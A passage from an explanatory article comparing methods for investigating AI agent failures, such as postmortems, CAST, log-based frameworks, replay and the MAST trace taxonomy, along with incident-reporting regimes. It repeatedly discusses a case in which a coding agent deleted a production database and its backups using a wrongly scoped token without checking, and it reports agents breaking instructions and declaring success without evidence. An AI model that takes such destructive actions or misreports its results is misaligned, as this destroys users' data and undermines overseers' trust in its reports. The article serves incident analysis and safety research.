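| Five whys | An hour or two | Nothing | Check each link separately; the choice of chain has no test |
| Postmortem | A few days | Facts about their systems | Test individual factors, and track whether similar failures recur |
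| CAST | Several weeks, with a trained investigator | Interviews at every level | Test technical factors directly; claims about management are much harder to test |
| Ezell framework | A day or two if the logs exist | Logs, versions and settings | Compare each hypothesis with the logs, then replay the task |
| Replay and ablation | Days to build the copy, then little per run | The model, the prompt and realistic tools | Built into the method, for whatever the copy includes |

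The 320 runs in the example would cost around $38 at the price Hassanzadeh Aliabadi paid, about 12 cents a run. PocketOS's task might need longer, more costly runs, but an engineer's time would still be the main expense.

An investigator can also use the methods in sequence, starting with a postmortem to list the factors and the Ezell framework to identify which evidence to save, then using replay to test the claims about the model's behaviour. CAST is worth the effort mainly when an investigator can get answers from several companies, which PocketOS probably couldn't do.

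### Trials that compare the methods

*Engineering a Safer World* describes three comparisons from aviation. Robert Arnold investigated one air traffic incident with both Leveson's approach and SOAM, the method Eurocontrol uses. He found SOAM good for communicating results but weaker on interactions between parts and on how systems change over time. Paul Nelson applied CAST to the 2006 crash of Comair flight 5191, whose pilots took off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky. Because their airport maps were out of date, he examined the company that supplied the maps and the regulator's procedures for checking them. He judged the official report too narrow. Margaret Stringfellow analyzed a drone crash and found every factor in an earlier published analysis, plus others at higher levels, such as the regulator's approval process.

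All three favour Leveson's approach, but each covers a single accident, and Nelson and Stringfellow worked on crashes that others had already analysed. All three also measured what an investigation finds, but nobody checked whether organisations that used the longer list of factors had fewer accidents afterwards.

A 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues, which Leveson summarises, has a better design because it tests methods against a known answer. It compared HAZOP, a standard way of finding hazards in chemical plants, with STPA, which uses the same theory as CAST but looks for hazards before an accident. The study used a fertiliser plant with a design flaw that had led to a fire, and neither expert team knew about it. The HAZOP team proposed 436 actions but missed a valve requirement that had contributed to the fire. This doesn't show that CAST is better at investigating accidents.

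None of these four comparisons involves an AI agent, but the fertiliser study would be easy to adapt. Researchers could plant a known fault in an agent's harness, give several teams the same logs, and see which method best helps them find the fault and make a repair that prevents the failure in replays.

### Sorting failures by their traces

An operator with thousands of failed runs can't hold a postmortem for each, so researchers have developed ways to label the failures in an agent's trace, the full record of a run. One of these is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Its 14 labels, derived from more than 1,600 traces, cover system design, communication between agents, and checking of results.

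*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to 310 runs in which agents diagnosed faults in computer services. Failed runs of Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest of the three models, averaged 2.6 kinds of failure each, compared with 4.7 for Kimi K2 and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B. Newer models have replaced all three, so the comparison between labels is now more useful than the scores.

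Some faults were common even in runs that succeeded. Over 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs repeated steps, which is often sensible when an engineer is waiting to see whether a service has recovered. Agents also frequently disobeyed part of their instructions and still found the right answer. So a broken rule in the PocketOS log wouldn't by itself show that breaking it caused the deletion. An investigator would need to know how often the agent broke such rules in sessions that ended well.

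Incorrect verification, such as declaring success without proper evidence, was much more common in Gemini's failed runs than in its successful ones. Sebin and colleagues call it the strongest predictor of failure, but their article lists it as fatal in one place and recoverable in another. Task difficulty may also partly explain the link, because hard tasks make both poor checking and failure more likely.

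They argue that rewriting prompts won't help Gemini much. They cite older experiments in which prompt changes improved performance by up to 15.6% and structural changes, such as stricter control over when an agent stops, improved it by up to 53%. These figures favour structural fixes, but they are the best results from separate experiments on different problems, so they don't show what either kind of repair would do for these 310 runs.

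A label also doesn't identify the decisive error, the step that turned a recoverable run into a failed one. At least three of the PocketOS agent's steps might qualify. It chose deletion as the remedy, used a token meant for something else, and sent the request without checking the volume. Correcting any one of them would probably have saved the data. If a tool picks one as decisive, investigators can test that choice by correcting the step and rerunning the rest enough times to rule out luck.

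### What incident reports say about causes

Most people will never see an agent's trace, so they depend on reports. The third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Ezell and colleagues quote, commits developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the authorities. A report must include the chain of events, as far as anyone can reconstruct it, and a root cause analysis, which should describe the outputs that led to the incident and "the factors that contributed to their generation". When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, the EU hadn't explained how to do this analysis or what evidence to use.

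The draft's wording would work well for a harmful chatbot answer. For PocketOS, it would direct attention to why Opus 4.6 produced the deletion command, and much less to why Railway's API carried it out. The developer who has to file the report also can't see most of Railway's systems.

Reporting has become somewhat more concrete since then, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still finds no consistent standard. The European Commission's template includes the questions "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and leaves definite root causes for the final report. The OECD's proposed form includes, from the start, a question about whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and offers categories such as human error and overreliance. Sidhu and colleagues worry that open questions with little guidance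 will produce uninformative answers. For example, someone could answer the Commission's questions with only "The agent ignored its instructions".

They also find no widely used system for reporting near misses with AI, though aviation and other high-risk industries routinely collect such reports. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. The PocketOS deletion might count as serious harm to property, but a near miss in which an agent found the same token and stopped in time would not. California's law on frontier AI would probably cover neither, since its definition of an incident concerns deaths, injuries, catastrophic risks and models that deceive their developers.

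Without better information, public databases describe the same deletion differently. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry, attributes it to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task". Nobody can confirm that claim about the agent's understanding without the log. The entry also reports a 30-hour outage, apparently based on Crane's remark that he had waited more than 30 hours for an answer about recovery. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page mentions a "broadly scoped API token", which both companies confirm. A researcher counting causes across incidents could therefore file the deletion under a confused model or under excessive permissions, depending on the database.

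Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that separates what the system did from why it did it. Reporters leave causes out of the description, then tick any factors they suspect, including the organisation and its policies. They must mark dates and the number of people affected as known, estimated or unknown. They don't have to mark causes this way, though it would be at least as useful there. Sidhu and colleagues also review an older classification scheme, Goals, Methods, and Failures, which labels each technical cause "known" or "potential". In the PocketOS case, the token's access would be a known cause and the agent's misunderstanding only a potential one.

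Insurers could ask for more than regulators do. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, and that they pool incident data. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. But a business has a strong reason to keep its agent's logs if it can't collect on its policy without them.
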